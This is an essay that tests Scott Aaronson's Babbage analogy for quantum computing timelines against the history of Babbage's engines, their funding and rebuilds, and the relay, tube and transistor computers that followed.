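# Historical analogies in technology forecasting, with Babbage's engine and the transistor as a test case

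## The Babbage comparison and what it claims

Forecasters often estimate when a new technology will mature by comparing it with an older one whose history is complete. The older technology is the *source case*, and the new one is the *target case*. If someone expects electric cars to spread about as fast as petrol cars did, petrol cars are the source case and electric cars are the target case. In one well-known comparison, the target case is quantum computers, which would use the physics of very small things to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers can. The source case is the work of Charles Babbage (1791–1871), the English mathematician who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer but never built it.

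The comparison comes from Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who studies quantum computing. In 2010 a journalist asked him why nobody had a quantum computer yet, and he wrote up his usual reply in a blog post, *What's taking so long, Mr. Babbage?* He imagined someone in the 1820s asking Babbage whether scalable classical computers would arrive by 1830, or maybe 1840. ("Classical" here means not quantum, and a design is "scalable" if it still works as engineers keep adding parts.) They took more than a century because technology had to catch up with theory, and in particular because somebody had to invent the transistor. Aaronson mentioned heavier-than-air flight as another precedent and concluded that there was "nothing weird or anomalous" about the state of quantum computing. He also gave this answer to the press, and MIT News lists a *U.S. News & World Report* article that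 repeats it.

### Babbage's machines and the transistor

In the 1820s Babbage was working on the Difference Engine, a machine for calculating and printing mathematical tables, not a computer in the modern sense. Navigators, astronomers and insurers relied on such tables, and the clerks who computed them by hand made mistakes. The engine was to use the method of differences, which *How Charles Babbage Invented the Computer* (Rojas, 2023) illustrates with the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The gaps between neighbouring squares are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the gaps between those gaps are always 2. To get the next square without multiplying, add 2 to 9 to get 11, then add 11 to 25 to get 36. The method works for every polynomial (a sum of powers of a variable, each with its own constant multiplier), and polynomials can approximate logarithms and many other functions that people wanted in tables. Babbage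 gave each column of differences a stack of toothed wheels, one wheel per decimal digit, and had each stack add its number to the next. He had a small model by 1822. The full-size design, which could only do repeated addition, called for some 25,000 parts, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Engines*.

Babbage came up with the general-purpose design, which he later called the Analytical Engine, in 1833–34, when construction of the Difference Engine had stalled. It had a *store*, which held numbers, and a *mill*, which added, subtracted, multiplied and divided them. Around 1836 he decided to control it with punched cards, an idea he took from the Jacquard loom, where the holes in a chain of pasteboard cards determine the pattern in the cloth. Babbage describes two strings of cards in *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864). Operation cards set the kind of arithmetic, and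 variable cards picked out the columns of the store to use. To add two numbers, the operator needed one operation card and three variable cards: two to bring the numbers into the mill and one to send the result back to the store. The operator could make the machine compute another formula by changing the cards.

The design also allowed for branching, or choosing the next step according to an earlier result. The engine could test whether a number in the store was zero and, depending on the outcome, wind both strings of cards back a set number of places, repeating part of the program until a counter reached zero. Rojas (2024), in *Unconventional Universal Computation in Babbage's Analytical Engine*, shows that these features were enough, in theory and within the limits of the store, to make the engine as general-purpose as a present-day computer, though some tasks would have been extremely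 slow.

So Aaronson's imaginary conversation is set about ten years too early. Moving it to 1834 still leaves more than a century before the transistor, so the error has little effect on the argument about delay. It matters a bit more for the comparison with quantum computing, which had a detailed theory by 2010, whereas in the 1820s there was no theory of a general-purpose computer for technology to catch up with.

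The Analytical Engine computed with wheels, whereas modern computers use switches that electrical signals turn on or off. On can stand for 1 and off for 0. Because the output of one switch can operate another, engineers can wire switches together to do logic. For example, two switches in a row pass current only if both are on, while two side by side pass it if either is on. Combinations like these can add binary digits and, with enough switches, do everything else a processor does.

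Computers have used three kinds of switch. A relay is a mechanical switch in which an electrically driven magnet pulls a metal contact open or shut, which is slow. A vacuum tube controls a stream of electrons inside a sealed glass bulb. Tubes work far faster because they have "no moving parts save electrons", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*. ENIAC, an American machine of 1945 with about 18,000 tubes, did 5,000 additions a second, according to Scientific American's *The Origin of Computing*, whereas Babbage had hoped for sixty a minute. But tubes are bulky and hot, and they burn out. A transistor does the same job inside a small piece of solid material such as silicon, and manufacturers eventually learned to put billions of them on one chip. Computers made of relays and tubes were already running when physicists at Bell Laboratories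 made the first transistor in 1947. The transistor made it possible to build bigger and cheaper computers almost without limit, which is presumably why Aaronson wrote "scalable".

In forecasting, a *wait* is the number of years between a stated starting event and a stated finishing event, so the wait for Babbage's idea depends on which events are chosen. It is 113 years from the design of the Analytical Engine in 1834 to the transistor in 1947. *Challenges and opportunities for quantum information hardware* (Awschalom, Bernien and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter example. Work on extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine circuits on chips, began in earnest in the mid-1990s, and manufacturers first used it in 2019, a wait of about 25 years.

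### The argument in steps

Aaronson did not set his argument out formally. It comes to something like this:

1. Babbage conceived of a general-purpose computer in the first half of the nineteenth century.
2. Scalable general-purpose computers were possible all along, since they now exist.
3. Nobody built one for more than a century, because the right components did not exist.
4. So a technology can be possible, and people can understand it in outline, long before anyone can build it.
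5. Physicists understand quantum computers in outline, and nobody has yet built a scalable one.
6. So the delay does not show that quantum computers are impossible.

Step 6 is the *possibility claim*. A forecaster who wants a date out of the same history has to add two more steps:

7. Quantum computing resembles Babbage's computing in whatever respects fixed the length of the wait.
8. So quantum computers will take about as long as classical ones did.

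Step 8, the *duration claim*, requires much more support than the possibility claim. The possibility claim needs only one true story, because one counterexample defeats the rule that if a thing were possible, somebody would have built it by now. The source case need not closely resemble the target, so flight would work as well as computing. For the duration claim, the forecaster must know why the first wait lasted as long as it did and show that the same causes operate at about the same strength in the new case. Steps 1 to 6 provide no evidence on either point.

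Taken literally, the duration claim implies a date in the mid-2090s, 113 years after the physicists Richard Feynman and David Deutsch were discussing quantum computers in the early 1980s. One reader of Aaronson's post offered four-to-one odds, on one-dollar bets, that no working quantum computer would exist by 2100, though he did not cite Babbage as a reason.

Aaronson made the possibility claim but not the duration claim. When a reader pressed him, he answered that his point was conditional: if quantum computing is possible at all, there is "no particular reason to expect it to be possible within (say) 10-20 years". This does not estimate the wait, which could be thirty years or three hundred. In the post itself, he wrote that he could "easily imagine" gradual steps towards a programmable quantum computer over the next couple of decades, which suggests he did not take the century literally.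 When an interviewer asked him for a date in Clearer Thinking's *Separating quantum computing hype from reality* (2024), he extrapolated from the measured accuracy of quantum operations.

Aaronson's answer was conditional. He based his belief that quantum computers are possible on physics, not on the Babbage comparison. The main obstacle is decoherence, the leaking of information from the machine into its surroundings, which destroys the quantum behaviour that the computation depends on. In the 1990s theorists showed that if the rate of such errors falls below a threshold, which Aaronson put at around one in a thousand per operation, the machine can correct errors faster than they build up and run indefinitely. In the post, he used the Babbage story only to counter one bad reason for doubt, the idea that such a long delay must mean something is wrong.

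The Babbage comparison also supports the remark about 10 to 20 years, but only weakly, because one example of a long wait doesn't show how often long waits happen. The state of the laboratory work supported the remark better, since Aaronson wrote that the most famous practical success to date was factoring 15 into 3 × 5.

Later uses of the same history further weaken the duration claim. In the *Scott Aaronson* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast (2020), Aaronson placed quantum computing at the very start of its vacuum-tube era. In 2025, Awschalom and colleagues placed it in the equivalent of "the early transistor age", while warning that quantum technologies need not develop as classical computing did. If these comparisons marked positions on a single timeline, quantum computing would have covered more than a century of classical history in its first ten years and perhaps a decade in the next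 five. They are better read as descriptions of a stage in which the parts work, but badly, without implying a rate of progress.

### What Aaronson's readers objected

The possibility claim is hard to refute partly because it is so weak. A commenter called tomslee complained that sceptics could hardly be expected to prove quantum computing impossible, and said that by the same logic he had a ladder to the moon he would like to see funded. Aaronson replied that he did not require a proof and would be happy with any interesting new science that came out of trying to prove impossibility. He also said he had no real quarrel with people who thought quantum computers were merely extremely hard to build. Such people can accept steps 1 to 6 and still expect no working machine for a very long time.

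Another reader, Hugh S. Myers, disputed the history. He argued that only a lack of funding stopped Babbage and that both engines would have worked with enough money, citing later efforts by IBM and a British group. The evidence is weaker than he implied, since the complete engine in London's Science Museum is a Difference Engine, and the Computer History Museum's *A Brief History* says the reasons for Babbage's failure are still in dispute. If Myers was right, step 3 would be false as written, because adequate components could have existed in Babbage's lifetime. The possibility claim would survive, since a possible machine would still have gone unbuilt for a century, though for lack of money. The duration claim would fail, because a delay that more funding could have ended would not show how long it takes to solve a hard problem in physics. Aaronson did not answer this comment.

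Aaronson did answer Kaus Hackula, who asked how many professors of scalable classical computing there had been in the 1820s, and how many PhDs a year. Hackula guessed that quantum computing had already passed the equivalent of the 1930s, counted in suitably weighted person-years of research. He was objecting to measuring waits in calendar years at all. Aaronson granted part of the objection: the number of researchers in all fields has grown exponentially, so one might hope for the time to new technologies to shrink exponentially. But he argued that the problems are harder now, and that a new machine must be better at something than every technology that came before it. For a quantum computer, that includes classical computers, whereas Babbage's engine competed with clerks using pencils.

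The wait for a technology is roughly the amount of work it needs divided by the amount of work people do on it each year. Hackula pointed out that the work done each year had grown, and Aaronson that the work needed had grown as well. With a hundred times as many researchers, a task that would have taken a century would take a year, but if the task were also a hundred times larger, it would still take a century. Aaronson said it was hard to tell which factor predominates in the case of quantum computing. In saying so he gives up step 7, because someone who cannot tell whether the wait has grown or shrunk has no basis for assuming it has stayed the same.

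One way around the difficulty is to use more than one source case. A *reference class* is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the target to supply a frequency or an average. Awschalom and colleagues, for instance, pair extreme ultraviolet lithography with a second chip-making method, atomic layer deposition, which dates from the 1960s and 1970s and reached microelectronics factories only in the 2000s. The two methods form a very small reference class. A *base rate* is how often, or how fast, something happened within such a class. In this one, both methods took more than twenty years to reach factories. That is not a sound basis for a forecast, because the physicists chose both examples to illustrate the need for patience. Aaronson's remark about flight suggests a larger class, technologies that people imagined decades or centuries before they could build them.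 But a technology belongs to that class only if it took a long time to arrive, so forecasters cannot use the class to estimate how common long waits are.

Sceptics can argue from base rates too, using a different reference class. The physicist M. I. Dyakonov used scientific bubbles when he predicted that quantum computing was nearing its end because, among other reasons, "20 years is a typical lifetime of any big bubble in science". In *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov*, Aaronson countered with Babbage again, this time as the author of a "noble failure", someone who failed only because he was too far ahead of his time. In the passage Aaronson quotes, Dyakonov gives no examples of bubbles that a reader could use to check the 20-year figure. Aaronson did not count how many noble failures later succeeded and how many never did.

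## Why the Analytical Engine was never built

Aaronson attributed the century-long delay to technology having to catch up with theory, and for a long time most writers on Babbage said much the same. In 1946 the Harvard laboratory that had recently finished one of the first working computers published a history blaming "his lack of machine tools, materials of construction and electrical circuits". Collier, one of the first historians to read Babbage's manuscripts closely, quotes this verdict in *The Little Engines that Could've* (1970) and argues that poor machining cannot fully explain the failure. He and later historians have proposed other causes: money, a quarrel with an engineer, endless redesign, a government that lost confidence, and a lack of customers. Which explanation is right matters to a forecaster because better technology removes only some of these obstacles.

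Most of the evidence concerns the first Difference Engine, which Babbage began building in 1823. The grants, the big workshop and the quarrel all belong to that project. The Analytical Engine never received a grant, and Babbage never ordered a full set of parts for it. The causes of the Difference Engine's failure therefore bear only indirectly on why the Analytical Engine was never built.

### What the government paid for

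In July 1822 Babbage wrote to Humphry Davy, president of the Royal Society, that success was "no longer doubtful" but that a full-size engine would be very expensive. The Treasury asked the Society for its opinion, and in May 1823 a committee replied that the machine would do what Babbage promised. That July the Chancellor of the Exchequer, F. J. Robinson, met Babbage, and the Treasury advanced him £1,500. Nobody wrote down what the two men had agreed. Collier points out that the Treasury may have expected £1,500 to be enough to finish the engine, or may even have meant it as a reward for inventing it. In his memoir, republished by Standard Ebooks, Babbage says he expected to finish in two or three years, at a cost of £3,000 or perhaps £5,000, and to pay the rest himself.

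Babbage hired Joseph Clement, a toolmaker and draughtsman who had worked for some of the leading engineers of the day, to make the parts. The work went slowly. In 1827 Babbage lost his father, his wife and two of his children, and he spent most of the following year travelling in Europe. By then the bills had reached about £3,500. When Babbage's brother-in-law went to see Robinson, Robinson would not admit to having promised anything beyond the original advance. Babbage appealed to the new prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, and the government eventually paid far more. In his Stanford talk *Babbage Difference Engine #2*, Swade (1999), the Science Museum's curator of computing, calls the arrangement "wonderfully muddled and terribly English" and says it had no budget, no delivery date and no payments tied to progress.

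In 1832 Clement assembled about 2,000 parts into a working section, roughly a seventh of the engine's calculating mechanism. It was the only working piece Babbage ever got for the money. The total came to £17,470 when the Treasury settled Clement's last bill in 1834, according to Swade's *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer*. A new steam locomotive, the John Bull, had cost £784 in 1831. Clement had made about 12,000 of the engine's 25,000 parts, and most of those were later scrapped.

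Work had stopped in 1833. Babbage wanted to move the workshop from Lambeth to a fireproof building next to his house, and Clement asked for compensation. When they could not agree, Clement stopped work and dismissed his men. The dispute was not technical, at least on the surface, but the break was a serious loss. The two had worked so closely that, according to the Computer History Museum's *Joseph Clement*, nobody can now tell how much of the detailed engineering was Clement's.

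After ten years, Clement had made slightly less than half the parts. At that pace, the rest would have taken another decade and perhaps another £17,000, and only then could anyone have assembled the machine and diagnosed any jams. The quarrel explains when the project stopped, but with so much work left, it could have failed for many other reasons.

The government did not formally withdraw until 1842. In the meantime Babbage had turned to a larger, more ambitious design, which, *Scientific American* notes, displeased the funders of the smaller one. An unsigned web history, *Analysis of Expenditure on Difference Engine No. 1*, defends the prime minister, Robert Peel, against the charge of acting rashly, since his cabinet consulted two eminent astronomers. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, thought the engine a waste of public money. John Herschel, an old friend of Babbage, was non-committal.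 Babbage blamed Airy's hostility on a personal grudge. He may have been right, but ministers could see for themselves that the engine was unfinished after nineteen years. The loss of confidence looks more like a result of the slow progress than a separate cause of it. It did hurt Babbage's later chances of funding, though. When he offered the government complete plans for a simpler Difference Engine in 1852, he got no encouragement, and a grant for the Analytical Engine was even less likely.

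Babbage inherited about £100,000 from his father. In 1878 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science put the cost of an Analytical Engine at tens of thousands of pounds at least, so he could probably have paid for one himself, though it would have taken a large part of his fortune. Lack of money held him back, but it does not explain why he hardly tried to build the engine.

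### A machine that nobody started

Rojas finds that nobody made a serious effort to build the complete Analytical Engine, and the historians agree on this point more than on any other. Bromley (1982), in *Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, 1838*, is a little more cautious, writing that Babbage "appears to have made no attempt" at construction during the main design period, from 1834 to the late 1840s. Bromley, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, spent years decoding Babbage's papers, which include some 300 sheets of engineering drawings and 6,000 to 7,000 pages of notebooks. If Babbage had placed orders for a full machine, there ought to be some trace of them in those papers.

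Historians differ about why Babbage did not try to build the Analytical Engine. Swade thinks the fate of the Difference Engine had demoralised him. Bromley thinks he preferred exploring ideas without the constraints of a workshop. Collier argues that Babbage insisted every design be buildable in principle but had no intention of building one while he was working on them. On this reading, he was a scientist who enjoyed the problem for its own sake, much as he enjoyed ciphers, and it is a mistake to judge him as an engineer who failed to deliver. These accounts are compatible, and there may not be enough evidence in his notebooks to distinguish between them.

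Babbage kept changing the design. Rojas traces the changes through numbered plans up to Plan 28, finished in the 1840s. In the early plans, a large central wheel carried numbers between the parts of the machine, and by Plan 26 straight toothed racks had replaced it. Each version was simpler than the last, but the top level of the machine stayed unfinished. Bromley calls programming by the user the least developed part of the design and could find no clear statement of which instructions the engine would carry out. In *The Analytical Engine*, Robinson (2015), who has built working models of several of its mechanisms, calls the engine a case of the perfect being the enemy of the good.

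Rojas also gives constant redesign as the main reason Babbage never finished the first Difference Engine. This is harder to accept, because Clement could not have made 12,000 parts without settled drawings for at least those parts, and the section he assembled in 1832 still works. The explanation fits the Analytical Engine better, but it is partly circular, since someone who is not trying to build a machine has no reason to stop improving it.

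Babbage took up the project again in about 1856, when he was 64, and this time he considered how to build the engine. Bromley reports that he looked for ways to do so at a reasonable price, and experimented with stamping parts out of metal and casting them under pressure. This is some of the best evidence that manufacturing held him back, because it shows that Babbage himself thought he had to make the parts more cheaply. When he died in 1871, he was building a model of part of the mill.

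In 1878 a British Association committee considered whether someone else should finish Babbage's engine. It advised against this, less because of the cost than because the members could not be certain, given the state of the design, that the machine would "run smoothly and correctly". Babbage's son Henry thought they had exaggerated the difficulty of turning the plans into working drawings. But he did not offer to build the engine himself, remarking that its history was enough "to damp the ardour of a dozen enthusiasts". In 1910, aged 86, he completed a section of the mill with the help of an engineering firm and had it print the first twenty-two multiples of pi to 28 places. Although the task needed only addition, several of the results were wrong.

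### Testing the precision explanation

The traditional explanation is that Victorian workshops could not make parts accurately enough. Swade found no evidence for this from Babbage's time. In 1985, at Bromley's suggestion, he and his colleagues at the Science Museum in London set out to test the explanation by building one of Babbage's machines.

The team chose to build Difference Engine No. 2, which Babbage designed between 1847 and 1849 using what he had learned from the Analytical Engine. They chose it because its drawings survive complete, while those for the first engine have gaps, and because it does more with a third as many parts. The full design works to 31 digits and has about 8,000 parts, split evenly between the calculating section and a printer, which the team left for later.

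For the result to count as evidence about the 1840s, the team had to limit the help they got from modern engineering. Bromley and a colleague, Michael Wright, measured surviving parts of the first engine and found that Clement could repeat a part to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch, about 0.04 to 0.05 millimetres. The team made no part more precisely than they believed he could have. They used bronze, cast iron and steel, as Babbage had, and chose the bronze after analysing old parts. Swade admits to one exception, a grade of spring steel that Babbage did not have, and says it affects only how fast the machine can run. The team did use computer-controlled machine tools, and they welded pieces that Clement would have forged. Their rule was that Babbage could have made every part equally well "but possibly by other means".

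The drawings contained mistakes. One large assembly did nothing. Babbage had provided no way to lock the number wheels once the operator had set their starting values, so setting one wheel could disturb another. The worst mistake was that the wheels turned the wrong way for the carry mechanism, which advances the next wheel by one when a column passes nine. The team wondered whether Babbage had planted the errors to foil industrial spies, but decided that ordinary slips were more likely. Bromley fixed the carry by replacing some of the parts with their mirror images. An extra gear made the handle four times easier to turn. Swade later said that nobody could have turned it otherwise, because one of the cams was too steep. The team made its corrections using only devices that Babbage had used elsewhere, and made sure that a later curator could undo the changes.

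The museum's team also ran into most of Babbage's other troubles. Swade (2000), in *The building of a time machine*, recalls that a small trial piece that added two-digit numbers was supposed to take one year and took four. IBM offered to pay for the whole project and then pulled out. The engineering company that was about to sign the main contract went bankrupt in June 1990. The museum hired its two Babbage engineers the next morning, and Swade posted the orders for parts that afternoon with minutes to spare.

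The engineers finished assembling the calculating section in May 1991, but it kept jamming. Babbage had designed it as a single block, with no way to disconnect the drive from the rest, so they had to probe with a screwdriver until they found a part that moved, then work backwards from there. On 29 November 1991 the engine completed its first full calculation, a hundred values in a table of seventh powers. It had cost just under £300,000. The printer was finished in 2002, seventeen years after the project began. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that Babbage was not stopped by the precision achievable in his time.

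That conclusion is hard to dispute for this machine, but precision did matter. Swade's team had expected parts made with computer-controlled tools to be interchangeable, but they were not. The engineers had to adjust them by hand to within a few thousandths of an inch, especially in the carry mechanism. The rebuild suggests that Babbage was right to insist on accuracy, though some historians had thought him needlessly fussy about it. His engines needed very accurate parts, which his engineer could make, but only slowly and at great expense.

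### What the rebuild leaves open

Difference Engine No. 2 is not a computer, and it is much smaller than the machine Aaronson had in mind. Bromley estimates that the Analytical Engine of 1838 would have stood about 15 feet high, with a mill 6 feet across and a store running 10 to 20 feet to one side. Nobody could have cranked it by hand. Numbers had to travel through long trains of gears, and since every gear needs a little looseness to turn, the errors would have added up. Babbage designed locking arms to push the wheels back into place at each stage. Bromley thought the mechanisms sound, but flaws can be hard to see in a drawing. The builders of Difference Engine No. 2 discovered that its drawings had wheels turning the wrong way, even though their plans were far more complete than those for the Analytical Engine.

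The rebuild is even weaker evidence about cost. Swade's team divided the work among 46 specialist firms, which made 4,000 parts in six months. Babbage had to rely on a single manufacturer because screw threads had no common standard in his day, and even two lathes in the same workshop might cut different ones. If Clement had made the 8,000 parts of Difference Engine No. 2 at his average speed and cost for the first engine, they would have taken nearly seven years and about £11,600. This estimate is crude, because his bills also covered new tools and a great deal of trial and error, but it shows how a machine that the best workshop in the country could build can still be a bad purchase.

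### The Scheutz engines and the lack of customers

In Babbage's own time, a Swedish father and son, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, read about his first Difference Engine in an 1834 article and decided to build their own. Their 1843 prototype had a wooden frame, and they made it with hand tools and a primitive lathe, yet it worked when they showed it to the Swedish Royal Academy. Two metal versions followed, one finished in Stockholm in 1853 and the other in London in 1859 for the General Register Office, the government department that kept records of births and deaths. The statistician William Farr used the London machine in preparing the *English Life Table*, a set of figures on life expectancy.

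The Scheutz machines show that it was possible to build a difference engine in the 1840s and 1850s without anything like Clement's precision. But they were smaller and simpler than Babbage's design, and they were unreliable. The Computer History Museum says that the London engine needed constant care, and Bromley blames the lack of locking devices like those Babbage had designed. Their unreliability supports Babbage's view of what it took to build a good engine.

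The Scheutz difference engines worked, but they did not bring the savings their makers had hoped for, and both men died bankrupt. If there was too little demand for a finished difference engine to make money, a much larger machine with no obvious customer had poor prospects. People had doubted the usefulness of such machines from the start. In 1823 John Croker, the secretary of the Admiralty, wrote that Babbage's invention was at present "more a matter of curiosity than use", although he thought something important might come of it. Others said that existing tables were accurate enough, or questioned the use of thirty or fifty digits when instruments could measure only a few.

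Supporters of Babbage's engines pointed to the mistakes in printed tables. Dionysius Lardner, a popular science writer, counted 3,700 acknowledged errors in a sample of forty volumes. But he published this count in 1834, after work on the Difference Engine had stopped. *Automatic Computation*, a study of Babbage's methods, argues that Lardner did more than anyone to make errors "the problem" that the engines were meant to solve. Some of the evidence of a pressing need for the engines therefore comes from advocacy for them.

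Collier argues that weak demand was a major reason the Analytical Engine was never built. Few people understood the machine, and few often had to handle large amounts of data or do complicated calculations. Farr, however, predicted in 1871 that an analytical machine would be at work "ere many years", and the committee of 1878 thought that a successful one might matter as much as logarithms had, but neither Farr nor the committee found anyone to pay for it.

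The Harvard Mark I, whose builders blamed Babbage's tools for his failure, was finished in 1944, but Collier also estimates that engineers could have built it in the second half of the 1920s. If he is right, the components were available for fifteen years or more before anyone combined them, so a lack of parts cannot explain the whole delay even in the twentieth century.

In 1864 Babbage predicted that half a century would probably pass before anyone without the help of his notes would "attempt so unpromising a task". Howard Aiken wrote the proposal for the Mark I in 1937, 73 years later, so Babbage was too optimistic by about 23 years. He thought the task would put people off, and did not mention components in that passage.

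### Plan 28

Building a working Analytical Engine would settle several of these questions, and a group of enthusiasts has been trying to do so since 2010. Their project, Plan 28, is named after Babbage's design. Deutsche Welle reported early on that the programmer John Graham-Cumming and Swade were leading the work. According to Rojas, the group hopes to finish in the 2030s, in time for the design's two hundredth anniversary.

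The Plan 28 team has so far mostly been reading Babbage's papers. Babbage described his machines in a private notation, and Plan 28's *Builder Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine* reports progress in decoding one type of diagram that uses about 90 symbols. Swade (2018) said the priority was a searchable database of the notebooks. Shustek (2024), in *Building the World's First Computer*, still described the project as investigating whether anyone could build an engine, and quoted its estimate of 15 to 20 years and $20 million to $40 million. Work starting in 2024 would therefore finish between 2039 and 2044, and would meet the target only if it took close to the minimum time.

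Len Shustek, who joined the project in 2023, has proposed starting with a simplified engine that uses Babbage's mechanisms without following any one of his thirty or so designs. He has written simulators and is 3D-printing trial parts, beginning with the carry mechanism. This approach is more likely to produce a working machine, but the machine would be weaker evidence about Babbage, because Shustek would be making decisions that Babbage never made. After more than a decade with modern tools, the group was still working out what to build, which supports Robinson's description of an unfinished design and the 1878 committee's doubts.

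### How much of the technology explanation survives

If "technology" means the ability to cut metal accurately, the explanation is wrong for the difference engines. The evidence for this is very strong, since Clement's parts survive, Bromley and Wright measured them, and a machine built within the same limits of accuracy works. The explanation is probably wrong for the Analytical Engine too, but nobody has tested that, and the long gear trains might have caused trouble even if every wheel was accurately cut.

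The explanation that Babbage lacked the technology is stronger if "technology" includes the means of making thousands of accurate parts at an affordable price. Clement's slow output and Babbage's late experiments with stamping and casting both support this broader version. Collier, who thinks machining is a poor explanation on its own, still says that the first Difference Engine strained the techniques of the 1820s, which made it expensive. He believes that an Analytical Engine would have been less of a strain in the 1860s, though he concedes that this is almost impossible to prove. Manufacturing cost was probably an obstacle for most of Babbage's life, though a shrinking one. Aaronson's reader Hugh Myers, who said that Babbage lacked only money, was therefore partly describing the same obstacle.

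Aaronson's actual wording is easier to defend, because he was talking about *scalable* computers. In the 1838 design, each number had forty digits and took up a column of wheels about 10 feet high. Swade estimates that a store for just a hundred numbers would have made the engine as big as a locomotive. Even if Babbage had finished it, engineers could not have kept expanding it for long, and cheap, powerful computers had to wait for better components. These limits explain why a completed engine would not have led to modern computing, but not why Babbage never completed one.

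Step 3 of the argument was that nobody built a general-purpose computer for more than a century because the right components did not exist. It should be that components were expensive, the one man with a design did not seriously try to build it, and hardly anyone else wanted it. This correction does not affect the possibility claim, but it further weakens the duration claim. Some of the 113 years were spent solving technical problems and some passed because nobody was working on them, and none of these historians offers a way to work out how much time belongs to each.

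## What happened between Babbage and the transistor

Aaronson treats the transistor as the end of the century-long wait, but several general-purpose computers were running on relays or tubes before the first one with transistors appeared in 1953. If those machines count as the end of the wait, the lack of transistors cannot have caused it.

### Switches without computers

The relay dates from the 1830s, the same decade as the Analytical Engine. The American physicist Joseph Henry and others devised it for the telegraph, because an electrical signal fades over a long wire. At the end of one stretch of wire, the weakened current worked a magnet that closed a switch, which sent a fresh current down the next stretch. Computers also work by having one switch operate another, but nobody in Babbage's lifetime built one that way.

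In 1906 another American, Lee de Forest, made the triode by adding a third electrode to the vacuum tube. A small voltage on the third electrode controls a much larger current between the other two, so a triode can work as a very fast switch. Radio and telephone engineers mostly wanted it to amplify faint signals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions tubes in counting circuits at a Cambridge physics laboratory in 1932, 26 years after de Forest's invention.

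At least two people designed program-controlled machines between Babbage and the transistor. *From Analytical Engine to Electronic Digital Computer* (Randell, 1982) describes the work of both. Percy Ludgate, a Dublin accountant, published his design in 1909. His machine was mechanical, like Babbage's, but would have taken up only about 8 cubic feet. It would have held 192 twenty-digit numbers and multiplied two of them in about six seconds. A single perforated tape would have controlled it, with each row of holes giving both the operation and the locations of the numbers. This was a simpler scheme than Babbage's separate strings of cards. Ludgate worked alone in his spare time and never tried to build the machine, and his drawings are lost.

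Leonardo Torres Quevedo, a celebrated Spanish engineer, went further. In a 1913 essay he took Babbage's engine as a challenge and argued that electromechanical parts (switches and magnets driving moving pieces) could do what gears alone had not. The essay included a complete design for a machine that would calculate one formula automatically, with branching. He then built prototypes, and in 1920 showed a Paris audience an arithmetic unit that took commands from a typewriter and typed back the answers. He had no plans to sell it. Randell concludes that with "the practical need, motivation, and financing", Torres could have built a general-purpose computer more than twenty years early. That is a judgement about one gifted engineer, and his prototypes, though they worked, were much smaller than a computer.

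Randell's date is a few years earlier than the one Collier gives for the Harvard Mark I. By either estimate, missing components had little to do with the last ten to twenty years of the wait.

### From relay machines to the microprocessor

In the mid-1930s several people began building computers at almost the same time, and none of them needed a newly invented component. Konrad Zuse, a young engineer in Berlin, started in 1934. By the end of 1937 Howard Aiken at Harvard, George Stibitz at Bell Laboratories, John Atanasoff in Iowa and Vannevar Bush at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were all planning or building new kinds of calculating machine.

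Zuse finished the Z3 in 1941. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it the first working general-purpose, program-controlled computer. *A Trilogy on Errors in the History of Computing* (Metropolis and Worlton, 1972) says it was made of relays and read its instructions from holes punched in cinema film. It did roughly one addition a second, the speed Babbage had hoped to get from gears. Rojas calls Babbage's figure optimistic and notes that Babbage jotted down other estimates in the margins of his drafts. The Z3 also had no instruction for branching, a capability Babbage had included in his design a century before.

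The Harvard Mark I, which IBM built to Aiken's proposal and finished in 1944, read its instructions from paper tape and could do about three additions a second. It used relays but still did its arithmetic with rotating wheels.

Tubes made a far bigger difference to speed. Thomas Flowers, a British telephone engineer, had designed exchange equipment in 1934 that kept three to four thousand tubes running continuously. He used that experience to build Colossus, a code-breaking machine with about 1,600 tubes, which British cryptanalysts were using by February 1944. Colossus was electronic and programmable but could only do one kind of job. ENIAC, which was general-purpose and could branch, was complete by late 1945 (some histories say 1946, when it was publicly unveiled). At 5,000 additions a second, it was several thousand times as fast as the Z3, which was only four years older.

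Operators had to set up ENIAC for each new problem with plugs and switches. The Manchester Baby, a small test machine at the University of Manchester, kept its program in electronic memory along with its data. It ran its first program on 21 June 1948 and carried out several hundred instructions a second. It also used tubes, although John Bardeen and Walter Brattain had made the first transistor work at Bell Laboratories in December 1947. Bell and Gray (1997), two veteran computer designers, write in *The Revolution Yet to Happen* that the transistor was "just a curiosity" at that time.

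A Manchester group had an experimental transistor computer running in November 1953, though it still contained some tubes. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, places the move to transistors in 1953–56. The integrated circuit, which puts many transistors and their connections on one piece of silicon, followed in 1958. In 1971 Intel began selling the 4004, the first commercial microprocessor, which held a computer's entire processing unit on one chip.

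### How long the wait was

The table shows the number of years from each of three starting years to seven finishing events. I've used 1837 as a reasonable date for the idea because Babbage wrote an account of the Analytical Engine's mathematical powers that year. The figures in the 1837 column would be three years higher if counted from 1834, when he began the design, and three years lower if counted from the engraved plan of 1840.

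| Finishing event | Year | Years from Babbage's account (1837) | Years from the triode (1906) | Years from the computer projects (about 1937) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 (relays) | 1941 | 104 | 35 | 4 |
| Harvard Mark I (relays and wheels) | 1944 | 107 | 38 | 7 |
| ENIAC (tubes) | 1945 | 108 | 39 | 8 |
| First transistor | 1947 | 110 | 41 | 10 |
| Manchester Baby (tubes) | 1948 | 111 | 42 | 11 |
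| First transistor computer | 1953 | 116 | 47 | 16 |
| First commercial microprocessor | 1971 | 134 | 65 | 34 |

Babbage's idea went unbuilt for 104 years if the Z3 counts as the first computer, or 108 years, until ENIAC, if a computer has to be able to branch. Once people were seriously trying to build a computer, from about 1937, it took 4 to 8 years. Computing became cheap enough to spread widely with the microprocessor, 134 years after Babbage's account. The 110 years to the transistor is the figure closest to Aaronson's wording, but it measures none of these intervals, because it starts with a design for a computer and ends with a component that nobody used in one for another six years.

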